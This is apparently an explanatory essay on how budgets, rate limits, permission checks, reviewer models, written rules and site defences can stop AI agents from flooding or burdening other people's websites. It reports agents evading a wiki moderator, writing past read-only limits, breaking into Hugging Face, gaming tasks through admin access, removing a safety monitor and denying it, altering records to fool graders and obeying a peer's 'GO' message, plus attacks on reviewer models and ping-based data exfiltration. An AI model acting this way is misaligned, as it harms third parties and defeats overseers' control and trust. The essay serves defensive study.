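An agent can act at a sensible rate and still never finish, so budgets limit the steps, time or money that one run may use. Common toolkits for building agents, including LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, already let developers cap the number of steps. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested three settings, the strictest of which ends a run after 10 tool calls and the loosest after 30. The paper's spending limit blocks the next call only after spending has passed the threshold, so it doesn't prevent the call that goes over.

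Developers don't always use these limits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could run forever. Their software traced the ways an agent could return to an expensive action and checked whether any limit covered the whole path. The researchers then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and confirmed 68 faulty loops in 47 projects.

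Nvidia publishes a virtual assistant for other developers to build on. If the model returns an empty answer, the assistant's code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and queries the model again until it produces something usable, with no limit on the number of attempts.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, which gives some support to relying on ordinary engineering. The true share of agents that can run out of control is probably higher, because the search covered only faults visible in the source code and left out floods of network traffic. The danger was mostly to the owners, since 65 of the 68 loops could run up the bill for model use and only five could exhaust the allowance of an outside service.

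One suspicious project found in the search turned out to be safe because a default limit of three rounds applied to it, which is a point in favour of having limits on by default. Hou and colleagues want toolkits to supply default budgets and to warn developers about any loop that a budget doesn't cover.

### "Bounded Autonomy" and the owner's bill

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a budgeting system meant to stop attackers from running up an agent's bill with oversized documents, misleading text or false error messages. A trusted program, the host, controls the agent and divides a task into fixed parts before work begins. The agent can plan freely within a part but can't create new parts.

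The host gives each part of the work a single budget of text tokens. It sets the budget 2% above whichever is larger, the number of tokens similar work used in normal runs or the number the first request needs. An agent doesn't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its name. It can start the next part only after the host has confirmed that the current one is finished by checking the business records, not by relying on the agent's claim.

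Every call to a model or tool passes through a gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves the most that the call could cost. Afterwards it records the real cost, returns the difference, and checks the result before the agent may see it. At any moment the books have to balance:

total allowance = tokens spent + tokens reserved + tokens still unspent

The total allowance is fixed during a run, so spending can't exceed it as long as the gateway measures correctly and the agent can't bypass the gateway. The host also sets aside 10% of the allowance for rescuing interrupted work, with at most three rescue attempts per run.

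Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, using two commercial models, Qwen and DeepSeek. They compared it with an agent divided into the same parts but without the budgets and the gateway. When nobody attacked, the limits did little harm. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of the tasks. With DeepSeek, the limited agent completed 86% and the other agent 83%. Average token use differed by less than 2%.

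Under attack the results varied a good deal. These are the figures for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Attack | Reduction in tokens used | Tasks completed, without and with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized results from a tool | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower with the limits |
| Padding that stays in the agent's working text | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| False time-out errors | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

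The design did best against oversized results, which are easy to measure. It saved least on false errors, which most resemble the repeated retries that can burden other people's servers. But the researchers injected at most four false errors per task, so there was little waste to prevent.

Stopping an agent abruptly left many tasks unfinished. Under attack, the limited agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks without the reserve for rescuing interrupted work, compared with 55% to 64% with it. An operator who sees a limit cause that many failures may well loosen it or switch it off.

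The design protects whoever pays for the tokens. A tool call that uses no tokens adds nothing to the main ledger, although a separate limit allows at most 400 tool calls per run. All 400 could go to the same website. If 1,200 agents each made one such run, the site could receive 480,000 requests without any run exceeding its budget. Chen and colleagues also exclude effects on the outside world that the host can't observe.

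The gateway gives strangers some protection. It checks for identical calls and repeated errors, and suspends an agent that makes no progress. If a time-out leaves it unclear whether an action succeeded, the host must find out before the agent may try again, so a customer would be less likely to receive the same email twice. The gateway could also keep a second ledger, with an entry for each outside website. This would need little new technology, but most of the benefit would go to someone other than the owner.

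### What a request counter misses

A limit of one request per second allows 86,400 requests a day. The agents on the German wiki posted far less often than that even in their busiest week, so the limiter in the example above would hardly have delayed them.

A lower limit for edits would have done more. If OpenAI had limited all its agents together to 20 edits per day on any one site, they could have made at most 600 over the 30 days of the main episode. A volunteer spending half a minute on each could have dealt with them in five hours. But 600 unwanted edits would still have burdened a wiki that people had almost stopped using.

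A limit on the number of requests also doesn't account for how much work each one causes. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that draw an agent into long chains of calls, and Chen and colleagues cite its finding that a single query could cost up to 658 times the usual amount. Limiting the number of queries would not have helped, because the user had sent only one. Websites face a similar problem, because searching a whole archive can take a server far more work than sending a stored page. Flesch estimated that each of the crawler's requests could download up to 10 megabytes, which at one request per second comes to 864 gigabytes a day.

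The usual solution is to require more permits for actions that use more resources, and *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* includes this in its basic procedure. A page might require one permit and a large file ten. The bucket then has to hold at least ten permits, or the agent will never get the file. A bigger difficulty is that the sender often doesn't know beforehand how much work a request will create for the server. It can deduct permits afterwards based on the reply's size and how long it took, but by then the server has done the work.

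The agent may also be able to bypass the limiter. A limiter built into the tool that fetches web pages counts only the requests made through that tool. An agent with shell access can write its own program to fetch pages, and a newly installed add-on may have its own internet connection. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a related gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed "ping", which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. An attacker could hide stolen data in the name of the computer that ping looked up.

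Christodorescu and colleagues blame that gap on excessive permissions and a failure to control where sensitive data could go. Uncounted traffic fits better under another of their general principles, "complete mediation", which requires every request to pass a check. The natural place to check traffic is where the operator's network meets the internet, since requests from a shell have to leave there too. A counter there can usually identify the site a connection is for, but it can't easily distinguish reading from editing because most web traffic is encrypted. The harness therefore still needs checks closer to the tools.

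Some requests reach their target through other people's computers. The agents that guessed at field names in the UN's statistics service sent their requests through an outside scanning service. A limiter that counted requests by target would have counted them against the scanner and not the UN. To count them correctly, someone would have had to program in the fact that this scanner visits other sites on request, and do the same for every similar service.

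### Permission to write and send

Besides counting actions, code can block whole kinds of action, such as editing pages, sending email or opening a network connection, until somebody grants permission. Security engineers call the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires "least privilege". An agent looking up wage statistics needs to read some pages but doesn't need to edit a wiki, so it shouldn't have permission to edit one.

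A harness that asked a person before the first edit to any new site would have alerted someone early. Willison's timeline of the wiki episode begins on 11 May, when agents posted "test link" edits on the practice page of another wiki, 13 days before they started on the German one. A harness with this rule would have stopped at the first test edit to ask.

OpenAI seems to have had a rule of this sort. According to Business Today (2026), the agents reportedly had only read access to the internet, but they found a flaw in the website that let them post anyway. Harnesses often separate reading from writing by the type of web request, since browsers normally use one type to fetch a page and another to submit a form. If a site accepts changes through the type meant for fetching, an agent can leave a message while the harness records an ordinary visit.

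The Hugging Face intrusion involved a similar failure. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct connections to the internet but let them use a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents could make that service send other requests for them. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely, and that the incident does not show that containment is hopeless. Their conclusion is fair, but both failures happened at a company with large resources and a strong interest in keeping its agents contained. A hobbyist is unlikely to do better without help from the toolkit.

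Permission prompts also take up the user's attention. Someone who has to approve every message will soon do so without reading, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a user may not understand what a prompt means. Prompts work best when the harness shows them rarely, for example once for each new site or recipient.

The hardest part is deciding what the rules should be. The developer of an ordinary phone app knows what it does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task may change along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues list turning such requests into precise rules as an unsolved problem, and add that a word like "harmful" depends too much on context for a formal rule to capture. A harness can reliably stop an agent from sending more than one email to a stranger, but a person or a model has to read that one email to decide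 whether the stranger would welcome it.

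## Safeguards that rely on a model's judgement

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gave their backup pages on the German wiki names starting with ZZZ so that the moderator would delete them last. Software that checked each edit separately would have found nothing wrong, because the wiki let visitors create pages and a page name can start with any letter. The edits were abusive because the moderator was trying to remove the agents' pages and the agents were working around him or her. To recognise this, a safeguard would have had to work out what the moderator wanted.

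The main argument for learned restraint is that nobody can list beforehand all the ways an agent's methods might burden someone. Programmers choose the agent's tools, but an agent that needs a wage statistic might use them to search for it, guess at the field names of a database, write a program that downloads a whole archive, or email a stranger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues more generally that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

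Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made an early version of the argument in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They proposed that a software agent should weigh the harm and other downsides of its actions as well as its user's goal. In one of their examples, an agent frees up disk space by deleting files that nobody can replace. Their agents planned by formal logic, so somebody still had to list beforehand, in a formal language, everything the agent must leave alone. A language model can apply an instruction in ordinary words, such as "don't make work for strangers", to cases that nobody listed.

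*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how to attack model-based safeguards, but it also notes their advantage over rules written in code. It describes such rules as fast and predictable but unable to judge whether an action is safe in its context.

A model can also read what a site's owner has written, such as a notice asking automated visitors to come back tomorrow because the server is overloaded. A token bucket would not take the notice into account. The model can treat the notice as information about the server and still decide for itself what to do, so this need not conflict with the standard security advice that an agent should never obey text it finds on a web page. Acting on a false notice also does fairly little harm, since the user only misses a page, whereas obeying a false instruction to send or delete something can do real damage.

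To exercise judgement, a model also needs information about other agents' traffic, which the harness could supply. With each page it fetches, the harness could report how many requests the operator's agents had sent to that site in the last minute and how much the site's replies had slowed down.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If only finished tasks earn points, training never rewards an agent for stopping.

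Suppose an agent in training scores one point for finishing a task and zero otherwise, with no deduction for harm to the website. If the agent is stuck and another thousand requests would give it a 1% chance of success, sending them is worth 0.01 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so training favours sending them.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was expanding the use of graders that check how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, and stopping earns 0.3 points if the task really was broken and nothing otherwise. When there is a 90% chance that the task is broken, stopping is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 points on average, while carrying on is worth at most 0.1 because the agent can succeed only if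 the task is possible. When the chance is only 10%, stopping is worth 0.03 and carrying on may be worth up to 0.9. The agent therefore gives up on hopeless tasks and keeps working on most of the others.

This works only if the agent can't earn the full point by cheating, and OpenAI's past training sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular minute. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent probed its surroundings, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Another agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents were rewarded. Probing of this kind became more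 common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it says that unstable equipment and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that each task can be solved as intended. Some finished tests have the same problem. The experts who built ExploitGym, the test the agents were working on in July, suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached the same conclusion, which appears to have led them to cheat. This is fairly good evidence for rewarding agents that stop, because at least some of the agents had already judged that their task was probably impossible but had no incentive to stop.

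Rewarding agents for stopping has a drawback, because customers want persistent agents. OpenAI also points out that a clever shortcut is sometimes exactly what the user wants, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. The method does little to prevent flooding when an agent can finish a task only by sending a small website thousands of requests. To prevent that, the grader would have to deduct points for the load on other people's computers. OpenAI plans more training against behaviour that harms outsiders, especially when a model can use third-party systems, but its plan doesn't mention traffic.

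### Written rules of conduct

A model developer can also publish a document that describes how its models should behave, and train them to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer who builds on the model, then from the user. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them.

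The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to minimise side effects and keep each action in proportion to its goal. They were to prefer methods that caused the least disruption to the user and to "non-users", which covers the owner of a website. It also barred models from contacting people on their own initiative. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model could suggest what to say but must never message the colleague itself.

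The 2025 document also required an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which set out what the agent could do, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to ask. Each scope needed a shutdown timer, after which the agent had to stop until somebody confirmed a new scope. An agent that passed work to other agents had to hold them to the same scope, including any request to stop. A shutdown timer would have ended the background programs that an agent started in *Agents of Chaos*, if it covered programs the agent had left running.

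OpenAI also recommended recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that the surrounding software could enforce it as a fixed limit. But the maximum cost refers only to the user's costs. The document's example side effects include the user's time and money spent on generating text, and web requests that carry the user's private data, but not the load that requests place on somebody else's server. A model would have to infer from the general wording about disruption that this load counts as a side effect.

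OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the five values that organise the new Model Spec. "Minimising harm" includes considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. "Care" includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Webmasters and programmers have had norms about polite crawling for decades, so a model that followed the rule about norms well would space out its requests even if nobody mentioned traffic. The update also expanded the guidance on side effects.

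At the same time, OpenAI moved the section on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though he adds that a comparison of the versions using Anthropic's model Opus turned up no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change matters in principle for third parties, because users can now waive a rule that protects someone else. Root rules still forbid breaking the law, so a user couldn't just order a denial-of-service attack, but heavy, lawful traffic is less well covered. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

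A stricter addition forbids a model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. This would cover an agent that sends its requests through somebody else's scanning service to avoid a block. OpenAI also kept, at root level, the 2025 version's rule that models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise. The rule matters because an agent that believes a website is simulated has no reason to be considerate to its owner.

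According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's rules do. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to extend decency and care to people it isn't working for, and to treat their instructions as information, not as orders. A model that reliably acted this way would need no separate rule about flooding wikis. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a particular flood violated the constitution, because a standard of decency sets no numerical limit.

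Publishing rules at least gives outsiders something to measure a company against. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

### The hundredfold drop

Developers can also put rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym would break into computers unrelated to its task. When the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold.

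OpenAI's technical report describes the experiments as preliminary. It compares the product setup with the shorter, more generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The product is ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. Codex's prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

The drop is large, but it is hard to say what caused it because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together. A harness can contain permission checks and other fixed limits, so ordinary engineering may explain part of the drop. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test the product's prompt in the research harness and the research prompt in the product's harness.

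The test also counted break-ins, which are a different problem from flooding. An agent that would never steal a password might still open 5,000 pages on one small site, because opening a page is normally allowed. Instructions to respect security boundaries may do nothing to keep a model from flooding public websites.

If much of the drop did come from the prompt, this kind of restraint belongs to the product, which is a problem for anyone who wants it built into the model. A hobbyist who connects the same model to OpenClaw, or a company that writes its own instructions, would have to supply it again. This favours putting default instructions to act considerately into the toolkits for building agents, for the same reason that a default limit on rounds is useful.

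### A second model that checks the first

A developer can have another model judge an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's own restraint. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, the harness sends a tool call that needs elevated permissions to a reviewing model before running it. If the reviewer finds the action risky, the harness blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI tested this system on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

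OpenAI also has a separate check for its "dots", agents that are always on and have their own computers. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes this check as running before the agent acts, alongside rules that users can set. The check is sensible because an always-on agent has more chances than most to bother people.

A reviewer model that examines only unusual permissions would probably miss a flood, because an agent with permission to browse can open its 5,000th page without any further permission. To catch floods, the harness would also have to send the reviewer actions that are unusual in other ways, such as a high count for one site or a first message to a stranger. The reviewer would then judge whether each action was acceptable.

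Monitoring takes place while the agent works or afterwards. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitoring model reads this reasoning along with the agent's actions and raises an alarm at signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. The reasoning can reveal an intention before the action does any harm. For example, an agent planning to name its pages so that a moderator deletes them last would probably write down why.

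In July 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it had in August would have called its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour during its investigation, when it knew what had happened. It could not improve them in this way for a kind of misconduct it had not yet seen.

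An alarm also has to lead to a stop. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the warning in late June, and one of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board a month earlier. Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody responds.

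Monitoring by a model that responds within an hour is fast enough to limit some kinds of harm. In their busiest week on the German wiki, the agents made an edit every 47 seconds, so an hour's delay would have left the moderator with about 77 unwanted edits instead of thousands. A group of agents sending 200 requests per second would send 720,000 in that hour, and a small site would go down in the first few minutes. Monitoring by a model therefore suits slow abuse that takes understanding to recognise, but fast floods need a counter that reacts immediately.

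A monitor that relies on a model's judgement also needs ordinary access controls to keep it out of the agent's reach. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. During the ExploitGym runs, some agents tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool the grading program. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors read, because the agents had no control over those logs.

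### Restraint that usually works

Unlike a counter, a model only tends to behave well. Small failure rates add up over long runs. If an agent makes a bad choice about somebody else's website once in every 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one bad choice in a run of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Large groups have the same problem. Suppose half of 1,200 agents would break into another system if nothing restrained them. Reducing that number a hundredfold still leaves six. In July 2026, the agents shared passwords and methods as they found them, so a few could do much of the work for the rest.

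Supporters of learned restraint can reply that a single bad choice matters less in flooding than in a break-in, because one unnecessary request does almost no harm and a flood normally requires a long series of bad choices. If its failures are independent, a model that is considerate 99.9% of the time will not produce such a series by chance. But failures often aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will keep misunderstanding it, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. A single decision can also have lasting effects, as when an agent starts a program that keeps sending requests by itself.

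Adding a second model to review the agent's actions helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. If the agent goes wrong in one run out of 100 and the reviewer misses one in ten of those errors, harm gets through in one run out of 1,000. But text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer, especially if both are versions of the same model. In the worst case, the reviewer would approve all of the agent's mistakes, and harm would still get through in one run out of 100.

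Fixed limits also fail. OpenAI's network restrictions were supposed to be absolute, but its agents found a way around them. Both safeguards are imperfect, but a developer can combine them. A shared limit on requests per site would cap the damage when the model's judgement fails, and that judgement would deal with unwelcome emails that no limit on quantity can catch.

### Talking an agent out of its objections

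In the July incident, some agents found the message board, understood what the others were doing and refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't join in. METR counted about 500 agents that used the board but did not take part in the attack, though the count doesn't show how many of them refused on principle.

Another agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's computers, but paused when it recognised that the user had not asked for this. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that the paused agent treated the message as authorisation, dropped its concerns and continued.

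Under the 2025 Model Spec, a message like this had no authority. Text that reaches a model through a tool counts as information, and only OpenAI, the developer and the user can give permission. The agent recognised the ethical problem but was wrong about who could give permission. This mistake is worrying for third parties because the open web is full of text by people with no authority over the agent. A spammer could publish a page claiming that all the recipients of a mailing had agreed to it.

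OpenAI ran these agents with reduced safeguards, and the main model was a research prototype not meant for release, so a finished product would probably resist better. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even after meeting "persuasive peers".

Some agents erred in the opposite direction and took destructive actions to stop the others from transferring private data. They may have been trying to protect Hugging Face, but nobody had given them permission for that either. The 2025 Model Spec told models not to enforce law or morality. An agent that decided on its own to guard a wiki could become another problem for the moderator. Asking an agent to be considerate therefore works best when it means doing less, by pausing, slowing down or reporting a problem to its user.

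The people in charge of an agent can also tell it not to restrain itself, or retrain it if they have downloaded the model's weights. A marketing company that wants to email 100,000 strangers, for example, will say so in its instructions. Learned restraint mainly prevents harm that nobody wanted. That includes most of the accidents described so far, in which no user had asked for a flood.

### The cost of checking, and attacks on the checker

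Having a second model review every step an agent takes doubles the number of model calls, so a 50-step task needs 100 calls instead of 50. A counter, by contrast, runs in a tiny fraction of a second and uses almost no computing power. The extra computation is one reason to use model review only for certain actions.

Reviewing models can also be attacked. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that text planted in a web page, file or message can make a reviewing model reason at excessive length, which holds up the agent waiting for its decision. Across eight leading models, the reviewers produced 13 to 63 times as much text as normal. In tests with complete agent systems, delays reached 148 times the usual time. When several agents shared one reviewing service, a single planted document could delay all of them.

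A developer can respond by capping how long the reviewer may think, but must then decide what happens at the cap. If the harness allows the action, an attacker can get a harmful action through by making the reviewer reach the cap, and if the harness blocks it, the attacker can stop the agent from working. Zhou and colleagues also found that a more capable reviewer can make the problem worse, because it follows the planted material more faithfully.

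Blocking is better for outsiders because an agent sends nothing to anybody's website while it waits for its reviewer, and the delay falls on the people who chose to use it. Operators have the opposite incentive, since they hear from a customer whose agent has stopped but may never hear from the owner of an overloaded site. A developer who wants to protect third parties should make blocking the default for actions that affect them, such as sending messages or editing pages, and could let the agent keep reading slowly while it waits.

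### Testing whether agents slow down

OpenAI's August reports describe a test that counted break-ins and a review of past training that looked for cheating, probing and unauthorised communication. The reports don't include a measure of what an agent does when a website is struggling, which would be a direct test of restraint.

A researcher could fairly easily test whether a model reduces its requests in response to signals from a server. A small practice server could gradually respond more slowly, then return the standard "too many requests" error, and finally display a plain-language notice that automated visitors should stop. With the harness's limits switched off, any change in the number of requests would come from the model. The researcher could repeat the test with an urgent deadline, with a task that can't be finished and with a hundred agents running at once. Repeating it with the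 limits switched on would show how much the model's judgement adds.

A test of safeguards that rely on a model's judgement should count the agent's requests instead of asking the model about them. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent could describe the waste its background programs caused but still left them running.

Until there are better measurements, the incidents of 2026 are a rough guide, and they are not encouraging. OpenAI's agents kept using the company's software-download service until it stopped working, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether the service slowed down first or whether the agents noticed.

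## What the receiving site can do

If the harness and the model both let a flood through, only the receiving site can stop it. Many programmers think that anyone who puts a site on the public internet must expect heavy traffic and prepare for it.

Criminals won't limit their own software, so a site needs some protection whatever AI companies do. The site is also the only place where anyone can add up the traffic from every company's agents, and its owner knows best how much it can handle.

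### Refusing and slowing requests

A server can reject a request with a short error message, which takes far less work than building a page. It can also delay its reply, or first ask the visitor to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that most people can solve but most programs, at least in the past, could not. Owners can make requests less work to answer by caching, which means keeping finished copies of pages. Many use a content delivery network, a service such as Cloudflare whose computers store the copies and answer most visitors for the site.

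The hard part is choosing whom to refuse. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a server that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 200. If the server has no information about the visitors, it has to drop half the requests at random. This keeps it running but also drops requests from people. If a page needs ten requests for its text, pictures and other parts, and each has an even chance of getting through, the whole page would load about once in 1,000 attempts without retries (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001).

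Servers therefore usually count the requests from each internet address. A site might allow each address ten requests per second. But everyone in an office or on a VPN (a service that relays many people's traffic) may share one address, so the site's owner might have to allow that address 100 per second. An agent that uses the same VPN then gets the higher limit too.

Counting requests per address doesn't stop traffic spread across many addresses. If 10,000 addresses each send one request every 50 seconds, none comes near the limit, but the site receives 200 requests per second.

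### A survey of 43 online collections

The GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school, studied how such defences work in practice. In April 2025 it sent a short survey to mailing lists for people who run the online collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports 43 responses from institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, ranging from national libraries to small community organisations. The lab followed up with 17 interviews by video call or email.

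The survey covered bots that collect training data for AI models. These crawlers mostly follow links by fixed rules, so they aren't agents, but they put the same kind of load on a server.

Traffic had risen at 39 of the 43 institutions. Of these, 27 blamed bots at least in part, and another seven thought bots might be responsible. Weinberg warns that people with bot trouble were probably more likely to respond, so these shares are likely too high for the whole sector. Respondents also had to guess where much of the traffic came from, because few had counted bots before a crisis. One collection recorded a million visits, but only 125,000 remained after staff filtered out suspected bots.

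The bots usually came in short bursts. One respondent estimated that the collection was overwhelmed once a day for about three minutes. Another could not open the administrators' login page during a burst. Some respondents saw requests from hundreds of thousands of addresses or more, and many of those bots would have caused no trouble on their own.

Bots also request pages that take a lot of computing to produce. Weinberg quotes Jason Casden of the University of North Carolina's libraries, whose catalogue received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On 4 December it received 11,329, from thousands of addresses. That averages only one every eight seconds and a handful from each address, but it counts only the searches with those two words. Caching helps little with unusual searches, because the server has no saved copy to send. Wikimedia had a similar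 problem with obscure articles, and attributed 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic to bots.

Thirty-two institutions took active measures against bots. Almost every respondent mentioned changing robots.txt, and none found that it cut traffic much. Reporting a bot to its operator, or to the cloud company hosting it, occasionally helped.

Firewall rules, which filter visitors by where they come from or how their software identifies itself, were among the most effective measures. One institution blocked the addresses of Alibaba's cloud service after finding that nearly all the traffic from them was unwanted. Others blocked all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil, including human ones. A more careful institution noticed a surge in traffic from Dublin and blocked only the visitors there whose software did not identify itself properly.

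Many institutions also used a protection service, most often Cloudflare's, and reported clear improvements. One institution still saw bursts of traffic on its Cloudflare dashboard, but none had harmed the site since it began using the service. Some institutions had no independent way to check how well the service worked, and it also blocked people by mistake. At one collection, the service locked out a school, and staff couldn't exempt a single address, so they had to tell the school to contact Cloudflare. The collection's respondent suspected that most people who were wrongly blocked never complained.

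The survey partly supports the view that sites can defend themselves. Many of these institutions did, and seven saw no need to act. But few expected their defences to keep working in the long term, and the cruder defences also blocked the public the collections are meant to serve.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Newer figures show fast growth, but they come from companies that sell protection against bots, and most count crawlers and agents together. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats*, reports a 300% rise in bot traffic in 2025, according to the security company Akamai, and says that AI helped drive it. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automated visitors at more than half the traffic to the sites it serves, with AI agents the fastest-growing part.

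DataDome, which also sells bot protection, publishes a more useful breakdown. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. Two Meta crawlers sent 49.7% of those requests, so the label "AI agents" is misleading.

DataDome reports separately on "agentic browsers", in which a model operates a web browser for a user. They sent 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. The September figure is about 0.7% of the quarter's average monthly AI traffic. A third of that month's agentic browser requests came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which became fully available on 22 September.

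The true share for agents is probably higher, because some fetch pages without a browser and others use an ordinary browser without identifying themselves as agents. Still, a museum site that went down in autumn 2026 was much more likely to have been overloaded by a crawler than by an agent. The crawler figures indicate what agents could do if their traffic keeps growing nearly fivefold in a month, but growth after one product launch does not establish that it will.

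### A list of requests and a name anyone can copy

A robots.txt file sits at a standard address on a website. One line names a bot, or all bots, and the lines below it list the pages the bot should leave alone. Some owners also ask for a pause between visits. The file can't block a bot, so it works only if the bot's programmer has written code to read and obey it.

Search companies generally obeyed because they wanted site owners to keep letting them in. A company that needs to copy a site only once has less reason to obey.

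To address a specific bot, the site owner needs its name. Each web request can carry a "user-agent" label, such as the ChatGPT-User that Flesch found in his logs, but the sender can write anything there. A bot may have an honest reason to leave out its name. For example, an agent that operates the Chrome browser may need Chrome's label for pages to display properly.

To check a bot's label, site owners can compare its internet address with those the named company publishes for its bots, or look up which company's name is registered for the address. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) describes both checks. They expose bots that falsely use a well-known name, but not bots that pose as ordinary browsers. Weinberg says that blocking bots by name gives their operators a reason to hide those names.

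Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports complaints from customers that Perplexity, an AI search company, could still read their sites after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all bots, and blocked the declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their content in detail.

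Cloudflare says that when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests then came from software disguised as Chrome on a Mac, which kept switching IP addresses. It reported 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. This is one side of a dispute, and Cloudflare sells tools that block such visitors. But anyone with a new domain could easily repeat the test.

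In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. But site owners can't count on this, because OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to this program.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, defends automated access to the web but wants it done without damage. It asks anyone who runs a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, to obey robots.txt where possible, including any limit on speed. It also wants them to label their requests with the operator's name, purpose and contact details, and to give site owners a way to report a problem or ask them to slow down.

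All three requests would suit agents too. A working contact would have especially helped the moderator of the German wiki. EFF accepts that waiting for bots to improve may not be realistic, and also advises site owners to cache pages, replace pages built on demand with static ones, and selectively slow down suspicious visitors. It cautions against CAPTCHAs, which can be hard to use and may compromise privacy.

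### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature gives an automated visitor a name that others can't copy. In the leading scheme, Web Bot Auth, the operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at an address on its website. Its software signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers at least the name of the site being visited and the times when the signature was made and when it expires. The site fetches the published key, checks the signature, and can then count, slow or block every request signed under that operator's address.

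Signed requests would help with floods because a site could count requests by identity instead of by internet address. If a company signed the requests of 1,200 agents under one identity, the site could limit them to a total of one request per second, however many machines they ran on.

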